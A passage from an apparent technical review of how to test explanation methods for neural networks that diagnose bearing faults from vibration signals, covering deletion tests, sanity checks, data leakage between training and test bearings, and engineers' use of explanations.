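These artificial impacts can make a faithful map seem unfaithful. In a fault window, they can keep the fault probability high after the real impacts are gone. In a healthy window, they can lower the healthy probability whatever the order of deletion, so a faithful map seems no better than a random one. An engineer can check for this problem by deleting random patches from healthy windows and watching the outer-ring probability. If it rises, the replacement is creating evidence of a fault. Filling the gaps with a stretch of healthy recording, faded in and out over a few cycles of ringing, should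 reduce the problem.

The choice of replacement can reverse a comparison. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested explanations of networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They scored each explanation by the area under its deletion curve, where lower is better. When they filled deleted regions with zeros, a vision transformer explained through its attention weights scored 0.211, and three other networks explained with Grad-CAM scored 0.432 to 0.525. When they blurred the regions instead, the order of the networks reversed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports a smaller change on breast scans, where the same two methods always did best but swapped places depending on the replacement. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that such rankings depend on the baseline.

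Blurring would be a poor neutral fill for bearing signals. Averaging over 10 neighbouring samples at 12 kHz removes about 86% of a 3 kHz ringing but keeps about 86% of the 360 Hz hum of the healthy CWRU motor, so a blurred fault patch looks like the signal from a healthy machine. A zeroed patch looks like the signal from a silent one, so a deletion curve is hard to interpret without knowing which fill the program used.

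### Scores that depend on the verdict

A network may treat the values that replace deleted time points as evidence for one class. If it has learned that quiet signals are healthy, replacing parts of a healthy window with silence makes the window look healthier. The probability of the healthy class then stays near 1 whatever the order of deletion, so the degradation score is about 0 however good the attribution map is. The same attribution method can score well on windows with outer-ring faults, where silence is evidence against the fault.

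Baer and colleagues found this pattern in public data. They tested five attribution methods on two types of network and four data sets, with replacements that included zeros, random noise, local averages and sign changes. The FordA and FordB sets, which contain recordings of engine noise, are the closest to vibration. On FordA, with a network called InceptionTime and zeros as the replacement, occlusion had the highest average score, 0.205. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for differences between classes, which for two classes is half the gap between their scores:

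DS_c = mean(DS₀, DS₁) − ½ · |DS₁ − DS₀|

The adjusted score was −0.001. Because the sample had equally many windows from each class, this formula gives the lower of the two class scores. The average of 0.205 therefore came entirely from one class, which scored about 0.41, while deletion order made almost no difference to the other.

The effect held across networks and attribution methods, although it was weaker on the other two data sets. Plotting separate curves for healthy, inner-ring, outer-ring and ball-fault predictions would reveal it in a bearing classifier. If the curve for one class is flat, an engineer should try replacing the time points with different values before rejecting the attribution map.

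### Tests that resemble the method

Some tests favour an attribution method because they repeat its calculation. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, examined a network that detects abnormal machine sounds from spectrograms. They divided the range up to 8,000 Hz into five equal bands, set each band to zero in turn, and recorded the change in the network's output. They calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the scores that each attribution method gave to the bands.

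| | All 14 machine types | Bearings only |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.889 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.054 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.424 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.400 | 0.311 |

Occlusion sets small patches of the spectrogram to a constant and records the change in the model's output, which is close to what the test does. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this gives occlusion an advantage. The result is therefore stronger evidence that Grad-CAM does poorly on the bearing sounds than that occlusion is much better than Integrated Gradients. The study of electrical waveforms includes a similar warning about its own measure, which checks how well scores match the effect of blocking one segment at a time.

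The bands are also too wide to test the details that matter in diagnosis. The CWRU resonances at 2.74 kHz for the inner ring and 2.87 kHz for the outer ring fall in the same band, so a map that highlights the wrong one could still get a perfect score. A test on a bearing should remove bands narrow enough to separate the two resonances, or remove modulation frequencies with an envelope mapping.

It is also unclear whether Buck and colleagues retrained the model. They describe a framework that retrains it after each band is removed, but their definition of the test mentions only masking the input. Retraining avoids giving a network unfamiliar inputs, but it measures whether the remaining bands contain enough information. If the original network depended on a resonance that was removed, a retrained one can learn to use BPFI instead. Finding out what the original network relied on requires testing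 it with its weights unchanged.

### Randomising the network

Another kind of test keeps the input window the same but changes what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two versions for images. In one, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and in the other, they trained the network on shuffled labels. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both cases. The researchers concluded that judging maps only by eye can favour methods that produce compelling pictures but are insensitive to the model.

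*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) adapts the weight test to time series. The test randomises the layers one after another, starting at the output, recomputes the map each time, and measures how closely local patterns in each new map resemble those in the original. On a vibration window, an attribution method passes if the ranking of the patches changes substantially, and fails if the map still marks the same 18 impacts in the same way when the network can no longer detect faults.

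Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline can seem to fail a weight-randomization test even when its scores depend on the weights. It multiplies each slope by the sample's value, so large samples tend to get large scores from any network, and the impacts may remain visible even if the slopes have changed completely. Keeping the signs of the scores, or comparing the slopes separately, makes the change easier to see. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that the original tests used unsigned scores and argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the network's weights. It also cites work in which the same methods performed very differently when the model and task changed.

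For an envelope map, an engineer can compare the share of the credit at BPFO between the trained network and ten randomised versions of it. A randomised network may give BPFO some credit simply because the signal has energy there. If the trained network's share lies clearly above the range of the ten, training has increased the credit at BPFO, which a single map cannot show.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a 2022 review, calls sensitivity to the model's weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, so passing a test of this sensitivity proves little by itself. For example, a map of random numbers generated from the weights would change whenever the weights did, but it would explain nothing about the model's predictions.

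### Adding noise and retraining

The noise test checks whether the map is stable. The engineer adds noise too weak to change the network's output, recomputes the map and compares how the two maps rank the bands or patches. On a bearing, the same ones should stay near the top. If the ranking changes a great deal while the probability stays at, say, 0.95, the details of the map are unreliable.

The comparison is fair only if the network's output stays the same. In the noise experiment from *LiteInception* described earlier, the network's confidence in an intake gasket fault fell from 0.854 to 0.626 with mild noise and to 0.339 with heavier noise. The blurring of the maps is therefore not a sign of instability, because a faithful map could be expected to blur when the network loses evidence for the fault.

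A method can also be stable but wrong, since a map that marked the first 100 samples of every window would pass the noise test perfectly. The CWRU experiments by Solis-Martin and colleagues contain a less extreme example. For both networks, explanations of similar windows varied less with TS-MULE, a variant of LIME that alters segments of the signal, than with LIME. But removing the parts that TS-MULE marked lowered the networks' confidence less than removing the parts that LIME marked (0.331 against 0.365 for the convolutional network, and 0.185 against 0.209 for the other).

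Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, show the same problem more clearly, although not on vibration data. They trained networks on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated jet-engine sensor data, to predict an engine's remaining useful life (RUL) in operating cycles. Each input window covers 30 cycles, and an explanation gives each sensor a score at each cycle. They compared Integrated Gradients and occlusion, both on an LSTM, with the attention weights of a small Transformer, which determine how much the network draws on each time step.

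| On 40 test engines | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction after deleting the top 20% | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles | 12.6 cycles |
| Remaining difference after inserting the top 20% | 11.7 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 39.1 cycles |
| Rank correlation of maps with and without noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rank correlation of maps from two training runs | 0.63 | 0.56 | not tested |

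All three methods passed the noise test equally well, but deleting the time points marked by the attention weights changed the prediction only about a third as much as deleting those marked by the other two methods. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on inputs rescaled to a standard deviation of about 1, so it was typically about a twentieth the size of the signal. Nguyen and colleagues call this level a convention, not a measured property of the sensors. On a real machine, an engineer should choose the level from the variation between repeated recordings.

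The training runs differed only in their random starting point, yet their maps agreed only moderately. Both maps may still be faithful, since two networks can reach similar predictions from different evidence. But each map describes only one network, so the highlighted frequencies may change after retraining even if the bearing has not.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend occlusion or Integrated Gradients in reports for maintenance engineers, with a deletion curve beside the attribution map and a measure of agreement between training runs. They accept attention weights as a plot over time but warn against using them to identify a sensor. The weights they used contain one value per cycle, copied to every sensor, so they cannot distinguish one sensor from another.

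The warning about sensors is sound, but the measured gap has several possible causes. The attention weights came from a different network from the other two methods. Their top 20% was six whole cycles, whereas the other methods could pick individual readings. The study gives no random-order curve, so the 12.6 cycles might be no better than chance. On two harder C-MAPSS subsets, with one LSTM each and 20 engines, occlusion beat Integrated Gradients by 60.8 cycles to 41.5 and by 51.6 to 35.1. Deletion and occlusion both set readings to zero, and this similarity may again explain part of occlusion's lead. The evidence supports using either method and does not settle which is better.

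### When methods disagree

Running several attribution methods on the same diagnosis is an easy check, and the results often differ. For each of 19 aircraft faults, *LiteInception* compares the five highest-ranked of 15 sensors under four methods, averaged over 30 correctly classified flights. For two of the faults, both in the engine's intake, no sensor was in all four lists. Overall, the methods still agreed more than chance would predict, since four random lists would have no sensor in common more than 80% of the time.

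The methods agreed less about time. For a cylinder compression fault, occlusion marked the first 9% of the flight, while plain gradients marked 30% to 90%, Integrated Gradients 22% to 90% and Grad-CAM 33% to 100%. The study interprets the early stretch as a sign that such faults leave traces early in a flight, but the other three methods do not support this. A deletion test could help decide. If the model relies mainly on the early stretch, replacing the first 9% of the record should lower the fault probability more than replacing other stretches of the same length.

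Methods may disagree because they use different backgrounds and measure different things, so disagreement does not show that one of them is wrong. An engineer should first give all methods the same output, background and patches, and then apply the same deletion test to each. Agreement does not prove that the methods are right either. For example, two methods that multiply slopes by the signal both favour large samples, so their agreement on the loudest impacts is weak evidence that the network used those impacts.

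### Signals with a known answer

All these tests compare a map with the network's behaviour. With synthetic signals, such as the simulated faults described earlier, the map can also be compared with a known answer. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-Based Fault Detection*, ran an early test of this kind for rotating machines. Each signal was a sine wave with rising frequency, as from a machine speeding up, plus two constant tones that were the same in both classes. In one class, they cut off the peaks of the sine wave at 0.7 and −0.7, which adds components at multiples of its frequency. A good explanation should mark these multiples and ignore the constant tones.

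They trained convolutional networks on spectra of these signals and reached 100% accuracy. The three methods then gave rather different maps.

- Grad-CAM ignored the constant tones and marked the added multiples. For the normal class, it also marked high frequencies that contained no useful information.
- LRP marked nearly every strong component, including the constant tones. It found more of the relevant parts than Grad-CAM but also many irrelevant ones.
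- Their version of LIME swapped whole frequency bands between the classes and recorded the loss of accuracy. It marked the right region and left out the constant tones, but only as a broad band for the whole data set, with no explanation for a single signal.

The networks could have solved the task in another way. Cutting a sine wave of height 1 at 0.7 lowers the component at its own frequency to 0.81 and adds a component of about 0.11 at three times that frequency. A network could use either change and still reach 100% accuracy. Mey and Neufeld define the relevant parts by the difference between the two classes' spectra, so their scores measure agreement with the data. They assume that the networks represent the task perfectly. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* states the same condition for synthetic tests and recommends reporting accuracy to support it. But high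 accuracy doesn't show which of two sufficient clues a network used. Hand-built models, such as the two in the earlier example, avoid this problem because we know how they work.

The transfer to a real machine had mixed results. Mey and Neufeld used recordings of an electric motor with weights attached to its shaft to create imbalance. In each recording, the speed gradually increased over a wide range twice. Accuracy was 99.66% on ordinary spectra and 98.49% on order spectra, which show frequencies as multiples of the shaft speed.

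On ordinary spectra, Grad-CAM marked the components that followed the speed, as an engineer would hope, while LRP mostly marked resonances at fixed frequencies. On order spectra, Grad-CAM became less informative, and LRP gave the clearest result by marking the first two multiples of the shaft speed, even though it had made the most false marks on synthetic signals. All three methods marked a large share of the input as relevant, although imbalance shows mainly at the shaft speed. Mey and Neufeld judged each of them only partially successful.

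Later work shows that a test with known answers can contradict a deletion test. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, placed a pulse, sine wave, trend or shift in level at a random position in a noisy series of 150 samples. The feature was either taller or longer in class 1 than in class 0. They trained two networks on each of the eight resulting data sets and scored the attribution maps by their overlap with the planted feature and by deletion.

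The overlap was better for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, and the deletion scores were better for class 0 in six. Across individual series, the correlation between the two measures ranged only from −0.18 to 0.291. Some of this disagreement can arise even when a map is faithful to the network, as the researchers acknowledge. If a network recognises a shift in level by its edge alone, a faithful map marks only the edge, and the rest of the feature counts as missed in the overlap score. Even so, these results are a reason not to treat a good deletion score as proof that a map has located the fault.

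A test for bearings therefore needs signals in which only one property separates the classes. The Python package *xaitimesynth* (2026) can help evaluate attributions on synthetic series. For vibration, one class could have 18 evenly spaced impacts per window and the other 18 impacts at irregular intervals, with the same ringing, the same range of strengths and no overlaps. Neither the pitch of the ringing nor the energy would then distinguish the classes, so a network that performed well on new windows would have to use the spacing. A faithful envelope map should attribute much of the regular-class output to the repetition rate and its multiples. Moving the impacts in a regular window out of step one by one should lower the network's output for that class, which would confirm that it had learned the spacing.

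## Finding out whether the model learned the fault or the test rig

A faithful attribution map can reveal that a network diagnoses faults for the wrong reason. On a test rig, each fault usually belongs to one bearing in one mounting, so a network can score highly by recognising the assembly instead of the damage. Ordinary accuracy figures do little to expose this, because most published tests reuse the training bearings. An engineer who wants to use the network on another machine can test it on bearings it wasn't trained on, or use attributions to see what it relies on.

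### How test windows leak into training

Researchers commonly cut each recording into windows, shuffle them and set some aside for testing. Ten seconds of CWRU signal at 12 kHz give 60 separate windows of 2,000 samples. With an 80% training split, about 48 windows train the network and 12 test it. The impacts fall in different places in each window, but all 60 share the same bearing, mounting, load and background noise. The network can label the 12 test windows correctly by recognising any of these. This is a form of data leakage, a link between inputs and labels that exists in the experiment but not in real use.

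Overlapping windows make the problem worse. If each window shares half its samples with each neighbour and 80% of windows are randomly assigned to training, 96% of the test windows have at least one neighbour in the training set. In the CS-SHAP experiments described earlier, each CWRU class had 119 windows, exactly the number of half-overlapping 2,000-sample windows that fit into ten seconds. If the researchers cut and shuffled the windows this way, their networks' 100% test accuracy was measured partly on samples that were also in the training data.

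Even splitting the data by operating condition, for example by training the network at three motor loads and testing it at the fourth, leaves the same damaged bearings in both sets. The network can still infer the label from whatever is peculiar to each bearing.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, using artificial data for which they could calculate the best possible score. They made up 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Each sample had three features that weakly indicated a fault and 48 strong features, one per bearing, that indicated only which bearing the sample came from. No classifier can exceed 90.3% accuracy on new bearings. When the test samples came from the training bearings, logistic regression, a simple linear model, scored above this ceiling and beat a small decision tree. On new bearings,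 the tree did better whenever training included at least four bearings. Testing on the training bearings can therefore also lead an engineer to choose the wrong model.

### Splitting by physical bearing

The remedy is to put all recordings of a bearing on the same side of the split. Scores then usually drop, but the drop alone doesn't prove leakage, because holding bearings back also leaves fewer to train on. Vieira and colleagues separated the two effects by training a network once and changing only the test windows. The table gives their AUROC results for a convolutional network on raw signals. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen window with a given fault gets a higher score for that fault than a randomly chosen window without it, here averaged over fault types. Guessing gives 50%.

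| Source of the test windows | Paderborn | CWRU | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 54.3% | 63.2% | 87.3% |
| Training bearings at another speed or load (Ottawa: with worse damage) | 86.9% | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| Other recordings of training bearings, same conditions | 98.6% | not tested | not tested |
| The remaining part of the training recordings | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

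On Paderborn data, the same network goes from near-perfect to little better than guessing when it is tested on bearings it wasn't trained on. The result depends on which bearings are chosen, with a standard deviation of 18 points over 20 splits.

The CWRU comparison is less clean because each pit size is on a different bearing, so a test on an unseen bearing is also a test on an unseen pit size. The researchers also trained each network on only three recordings, one per fault type, and left out healthy signals. The gap on the Ottawa data is much smaller, probably because the experimenters recorded each bearing when healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged, so recognising the bearing does not reveal whether it is damaged.

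In a second set of experiments, with tuned models and 100 splits by bearing, scores depended on the type of input. On Paderborn data, a network scored 55.1% from raw signals and 79.6% from envelope spectra. On CWRU, the best neural network scored 74.5%, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 85.1% using measures that included the strength of the characteristic fault frequencies. Training on more bearings also improved the scores, even with the same number of training samples.

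Other studies report similar drops. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) cites a simple classifier whose accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.5% when the data were split by bearing. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* compares six conventional methods on data from McMaster and Paderborn universities and finds that accuracy differs by over 40% depending on the split.

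Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, report macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall. They never split a recording between training and test data, but the same bearing sometimes appears in both. On CWRU, their network scored 1.000 at a new load with the same damaged bearings, and another network scored 0.512 on a new pit size. On Paderborn data, networks scored 0.537 at a new speed with the same bearings and 0.326 on new bearings, where guessing among the four classes would give about 0.25. The test on new bearings held back only one bearing per class, so its exact score means little. The speed result shows that a network can also fail on bearings it was trained on.

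Some evidence points the other way. Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues (2016) introduced the Paderborn data in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems*. According to Vieira and colleagues, Lessmeier's group reached 98.3% accuracy with a split by bearing, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce this when they followed the published instructions.

Leaky tests remain common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. All 18 reported results above 94%.

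The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on how the data were split. Medapati (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Multi-Sensor Data for Motor Condition Monitoring*, tested networks on four years of recordings from one test bed at the motor manufacturer ABB, holding back one of 57 speeds at a time. One network told healthy from damaged with 99.81% accuracy. The speeds run from 0 to 1,500 revolutions per minute, so the training data typically included a speed only about 26 revolutions per minute from the one held back. The test shows that the network can fill in small gaps between speeds, but not how well it would do on another bearing.

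Plant records often identify the sensor but not the bearing. Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out whole sensors, or groups of neighbouring sensors, for testing, because a sensor also picks up vibration from nearby bearings.

### Networks that recognise a frequency profile

Splitting the training and test data by bearing can reveal that a network fails, but not what it learned instead of the fault. In *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2021), Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues, most of them at the bearing maker SKF, used attributions to investigate what networks had learned. They trained two convolutional networks on spectrograms of half-second CWRU windows. The networks had to distinguish 12 classes (healthy and 11 combinations of fault location and pit size) and reached 94.8% and 96.9% accuracy.

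Grad-CAM marked horizontal bands in the spectrograms. These bands are frequencies at which the rig rings throughout the window. The researchers suspected that the networks used these bands and ignored timing, and tested this by changing the inputs in two ways.

- They replaced each row of the spectrogram, which holds one frequency band over time, with its average. This removes all timing and keeps the frequency profile. Accuracy barely changed.
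- They scaled each row to the same energy. This removes the average frequency profile and keeps the timing. Accuracy collapsed in most classes.

Both changes produce inputs unlike the training data, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why only the second did much harm. The networks had learned an average frequency profile for each class. One classified a spectrogram of random noise, with high confidence, as the outer-ring fault with a 0.021-inch pit.

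The researchers repeated the experiment on SKF's recordings of a different bearing, with outer-ring defects from 0.1 to 8 mm long, and found the same pattern. The two networks scored 0.837 and 0.880 overall, but neither correctly identified any healthy windows. When the researchers grouped the CWRU Grad-CAM maps by appearance, the groups matched the positions of the sensors. The networks had apparently learned a separate profile of the same fault for each path from the bearing to a sensor.

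These profiles could contain some information about the damage, since a defect can change how a structure rings. Liefstingh and colleagues allow for this but point out that such changes would not carry over to other machines. Each CWRU class is also essentially one bearing, so their test could not separate the effect of a pit from the effect of the assembly around it.

The finding about timing depends on the input. Each spectrogram column covers 256 samples, or 21 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 128 samples, so half a second gives about 45 columns. A CWRU outer-ring fault produces about 54 impacts in that time. The spectrograms therefore blurred the individual impacts and left the networks little rhythm to learn. A network trained on raw signals might use the rhythm, although the Paderborn results above show that it can also fail to learn anything that transfers.

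An engineer with access to the machine could check directly whether the network has learned the mounting by removing a healthy bearing, reinstalling it and recording again. If the fault output rises, the network is responding to the assembly.

### Scoring how well a model matches an engineer

Decker and colleagues used the envelope mapping to quantify this kind of audit. They trained three networks to separate healthy bearings from outer-ring faults in the Paderborn data: a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a fully connected network, in which every sample has its own weights. The 10,950 training windows came from healthy and artificially damaged bearings at 1,500 revolutions per minute, with about 52% of them faulty. One test used genuine damage, and another used genuine damage at 900 revolutions per minute, with 3,070 windows, 45% of them faulty. The envelope rule described earlier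 took the place of an engineer.

| Precision / recall | Artificial damage (training) | Genuine damage | Genuine damage, 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.992 / 0.999 | 0.988 / 0.956 | 0.994 / 0.581 |
| LSTM | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.814 | 0.996 / 0.524 |
| Fully connected | 0.980 / 0.996 | 0.958 / 0.639 | 0.487 / 0.462 |
| Envelope rule | 0.949 / 0.815 | 0.701 / 0.751 | 0.657 / 0.844 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of faulty windows that raised an alarm. The networks' scores are nearly the same in the training columns, but on genuine damage the CNN missed 4% of faulty windows and the fully connected network missed 36%. At 900 revolutions per minute, the CNN missed 42%. Its F1 score at that speed, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73, against 0.74 for the envelope rule. The rule had the advantage of using the shaft speed to find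 BPFO, and its threshold was tuned to maximize its F1 score on each data set.

To measure alignment, they computed attributions φ over the envelope spectrum and collected the frequencies that an engineer would check in a set I. It contains BPFO and ten further multiples, each with the 2% margin described earlier. The Informative Attribution Share (IAS) is the share of the total attribution that falls on these frequencies:

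IAS = Σ_(i in I) |φ_i| / Σ_i |φ_i|

The Informative Signal to Noise Ratio (ISNR) compares squared scores inside and outside the set, in decibels:

ISNR = 10 · log₁₀( Σ_(i in I) φ_i² / Σ_(i not in I) φ_i² )

Squaring reduces the effect of many tiny scores. Suppose BPFO has a score of 0.2 and each of 8,000 other frequencies has a score of 0.0001. The IAS is only 20%, because the tiny scores add up to 0.8. The ISNR is 27 dB, because the square of 0.2 is 500 times the sum of the other squares.

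Neither number means much without knowing what an uninformative map would score. From the geometry that Lessmeier and colleagues list, BPFO is 76.4 Hz at 1,500 revolutions per minute. The eleven margins add up to

0.04 × 76.4 × (1 + 2 + … + 11) ≈ 202 Hz

of a spectrum that runs to 32,000 Hz. A map that spread its scores evenly would therefore have an IAS of about 0.6% and an ISNR of about −22 dB. An IAS of 6% looks low but is ten times the even share, and a negative ISNR can still reflect a strong preference for BPFO.

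The even share also depends on speed. At 900 revolutions per minute, BPFO is 45.8 Hz and the margins are narrower, so the share falls to just under 0.4%. A window of 16,000 samples at 64 kHz gives a spectrum with frequencies 4 Hz apart, and none lies within 2% of 45.8 Hz. Unless the program uses the nearest frequency, the score leaves out BPFO and counts only its multiples. Decker and colleagues found low alignment for all three networks at 900 revolutions per minute, and the measure, rather than the networks, may account for some of that.

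### Does alignment predict how a model will do?

For each network, Decker and colleagues computed both scores on 200 training windows and 200 windows from the 900 rpm set that the network had classified as faulty. They used four attribution methods and separated the training faults that the envelope rule detects from those it misses. On detectable faults, the CNN had the highest alignment, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. The networks ranked in the same order for recall on genuine damage. The researchers concluded that the scores can help to choose between models and predict how they will generalise.

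That conclusion rests on only three networks, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The design of the networks might also explain both rankings. A fully connected network has to learn the same impact separately for every position in the window, which could lower its recall and blur its attributions without either causing the other. The alignment scores on training data also did not predict that the CNN would miss 42% of faults at another speed. The score did fall along with recall on the 900 rpm windows, but computing it requires recordings at that speed. It doesn't require labels, so it is useful in a plant where nobody has confirmed any faults yet.

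All three networks had higher alignment on detectable faults, but this is weaker evidence of expert-like reasoning than it seems, because the envelope rule selects windows with high energy at BPFO and its multiples. Even for model B, which only measures energy, attributions to these frequencies would be higher in those windows. The comparison with randomised networks described earlier would show how much of the alignment comes from training.

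Low alignment on a particular fault is not a sign of error. On genuine damage, the envelope rule missed 24.9% of the faulty windows, while the CNN missed only 4.4%. The CNN therefore caught at least 82% of the windows the rule missed, even if all of its own misses were among them. For such faults, an engineer would not expect a peak at BPFO in the map. The CNN may have found real evidence that envelope analysis overlooks, or something about the rig, and IAS cannot distinguish the two. Comparing maps over plain frequencies at two shaft speeds gives a partial answer, because only components tied to rotation move with the speed.

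The Paderborn tests also shared healthy bearings with the training data. Paderborn University's *Data Sets and Download* lists only six healthy bearings, with 20 recordings of four seconds for each operating condition. Three of the four conditions run at 1,500 revolutions per minute. A recording holds 16 windows, so at this speed there are at most

6 × 3 × 20 × 16 = 5,760

healthy windows without overlap. About 5,250 of the training windows were healthy. Five bearings could supply only 4,800, so the training set must have included all six, which left no new healthy bearing for either test.

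Some healthy windows appear to have been in both the training and test sets. The envelope rule's reported precision and recall on genuine damage imply about 0.32 false alarms per faulty window. The paper gives the test size as 4,059 windows, which could mean the faulty ones or all of them. Either way, the test needs at least 985 healthy windows, but only about 500 were left over from training. This assumes that the test also ran at 1,500 revolutions per minute.

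The networks' high precision on genuine damage is hard to interpret because the training and test data share the same six healthy bearings. A network that memorised those bearings and called everything else faulty would also have scored well. The 900 rpm results make this shortcut unlikely, since it would have produced many false alarms and few missed faults, whereas the CNN raised only about five false alarms and missed nearly 600 faults. Still, the experiment can't show how often the CNN would raise a false alarm on a seventh healthy bearing.

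In a similar test, Knap and colleagues trained a network on artificial damage and five healthy bearings, then tested it on genuine damage and a sixth healthy bearing kept out of training. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.637, while the CNN's F1 score for faults was 0.97. Unlike the CNN's task, theirs included inner-ring faults and had three classes, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the shared bearings. It does suggest that moving from artificial to genuine damage is harder than the CNN's score implies.

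### Testing for a concept with simulated vibration

In their vibration-concepts study, Decker and colleagues use Concept Activation Vectors to test whether a network responds to the repetition rate itself. This method from image recognition can show, for example, whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras.

1. Simulate 200 signals in which a ringing repeats at BPFO, varying the pitch, strength, decay, noise and starting time. Simulate 200 more in which it repeats at random rates.
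2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, the internal values, in the layer before the output.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the BPFO signals, is the concept vector v.
4. Take 100 real outer-ring windows. For each, compute the slope of the outer-ring score with respect to the activations, and multiply it by v. A positive result means that a little more of the concept would raise the score.
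5. Report the share of windows with a positive result, called the TCAV score.

The two simulated sets differ systematically only in repetition rate, so the vector should represent that rate and not the pitch of the ringing. If a linear classifier can't separate the sets in step 3, the vector does not represent the concept and the score is meaningless.

Decker and colleagues trained LeNet, AlexNet, ResNet, DenseNet and a vision transformer on CWRU and Paderborn data. Only DenseNet and ResNet met the precondition consistently. The other three still classified CWRU windows very accurately, so a network doesn't need to represent the repetition rate in this form to do well on such a test.

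On CWRU, DenseNet had higher TCAV scores than ResNet for every fault type and speed, although their accuracies were almost the same. The researchers would therefore choose DenseNet. On artificial Paderborn damage, both networks' scores were mostly around or well below 50%, so they separated the classes by some other pattern. On genuine damage, DenseNet's TCAV score was about 80% for outer-ring faults and much lower for inner-ring faults. The test results confirmed this weakness, as DenseNet recognised 89% of outer-ring windows but only 60% of inner-ring windows, although this is a single network.

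The percentages may be coarser than they look. In standard versions of both networks, the last hidden layer feeds directly into a linear output layer. The gradient of a raw class score with respect to that hidden layer is therefore the same for every window, so each concept vector gives a TCAV score of either 0 or 1. Decker and colleagues averaged ten repetitions with new simulated signals. If they used raw scores at that layer, 80% means that the TCAV score was 1 in eight repetitions, and the 100 real windows add no information. Using probabilities or an earlier layer would avoid this.

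They also split each data set 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, and do not mention keeping each bearing's data within one set. So there is no evidence yet that DenseNet would also score higher on a new bearing.

The experiments by Vieira and colleagues could easily be reused to find out. They trained networks on 100 different splits of the Paderborn bearings, and the raw-signal networks' scores on unseen bearings varied with a standard deviation of nearly 20 points. Their code is public, so anyone could retrain these networks, compute IAS and TCAV scores on the training bearings alone, and check whether the networks with higher IAS and TCAV scores do better on the held-out bearings. That would test the claim on 100 networks instead of three.

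## How engineers judge the explanations they are given

The tests described so far compare a map with the network it explains, or with what an engineer would expect to find in the signal, but they don't involve anyone reading the map. An engineer may misread a faithful map, or read it correctly and still make the decision they would have made without it, so some researchers also test explanations on people. Their results are easy to misinterpret because the experiments use similar names for different measurements.

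An explanation may please an engineer, improve their understanding of the model, increase their trust in it, or help them make better decisions. Any of these effects can occur without the others, so each needs its own measure.

| Effect | Usual measure | Example for an outer-ring alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | ratings of how clear, complete or helpful the explanation seems | "This map was helpful", from 1 to 5 |
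| Understanding | predicting the model's output for new inputs, or describing the rule it follows | Will the network raise an alarm for this window? |
| Trust | ratings of confidence in the model or its prediction | "I trust this diagnosis", from 1 to 5 |
| Better decisions | share of correct final decisions, with and without the explanation | Did the engineer stop the machines with damaged bearings and leave the others running? |

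Many studies ask people to rate their own understanding, but these ratings measure how confident people feel, which can differ greatly from how well they predict the model's output. Trust also differs from reliance, which is what people do with a prediction. Studies of appropriate reliance need to measure both how often people follow the model when it is right and how often they overrule it when it is wrong. An engineer who accepts every alarm follows all the correct ones but overrules none of the false ones.

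Researchers rarely measure how engineers judge explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that most work in machine learning relies on computational scores, partly because studies with people take time and money. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that most user studies do not describe their participants' expertise fully enough to compare results. It recommends reporting knowledge of the domain, of AI and of data analysis separately. In bearing diagnosis, different people often have these kinds of knowledge. For example, a vibration analyst who reads envelope spectra every day may never have seen a Shapley value.

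### Expertise and reliance

Expertise seems to change how people use explanations. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for differences between expert and novice users of interpretable machine learning, and look for designs that support both experts' reasoning and novices' exploration. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds with the help of an AI, particularly non-experts.

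An experienced vibration analyst might understand an explanation well but rely on it little. If the analyst has already found peaks at BPFO and its multiples in the envelope spectrum, a map that marks the same peaks adds little to the diagnosis. But in the Paderborn experiment described earlier, a network recognised most of the faulty windows that a simple envelope rule missed. An analyst who trusts only the envelope spectrum would overrule these correct alarms. Measuring how often analysts decide correctly in such cases would take a controlled experiment with known faults.

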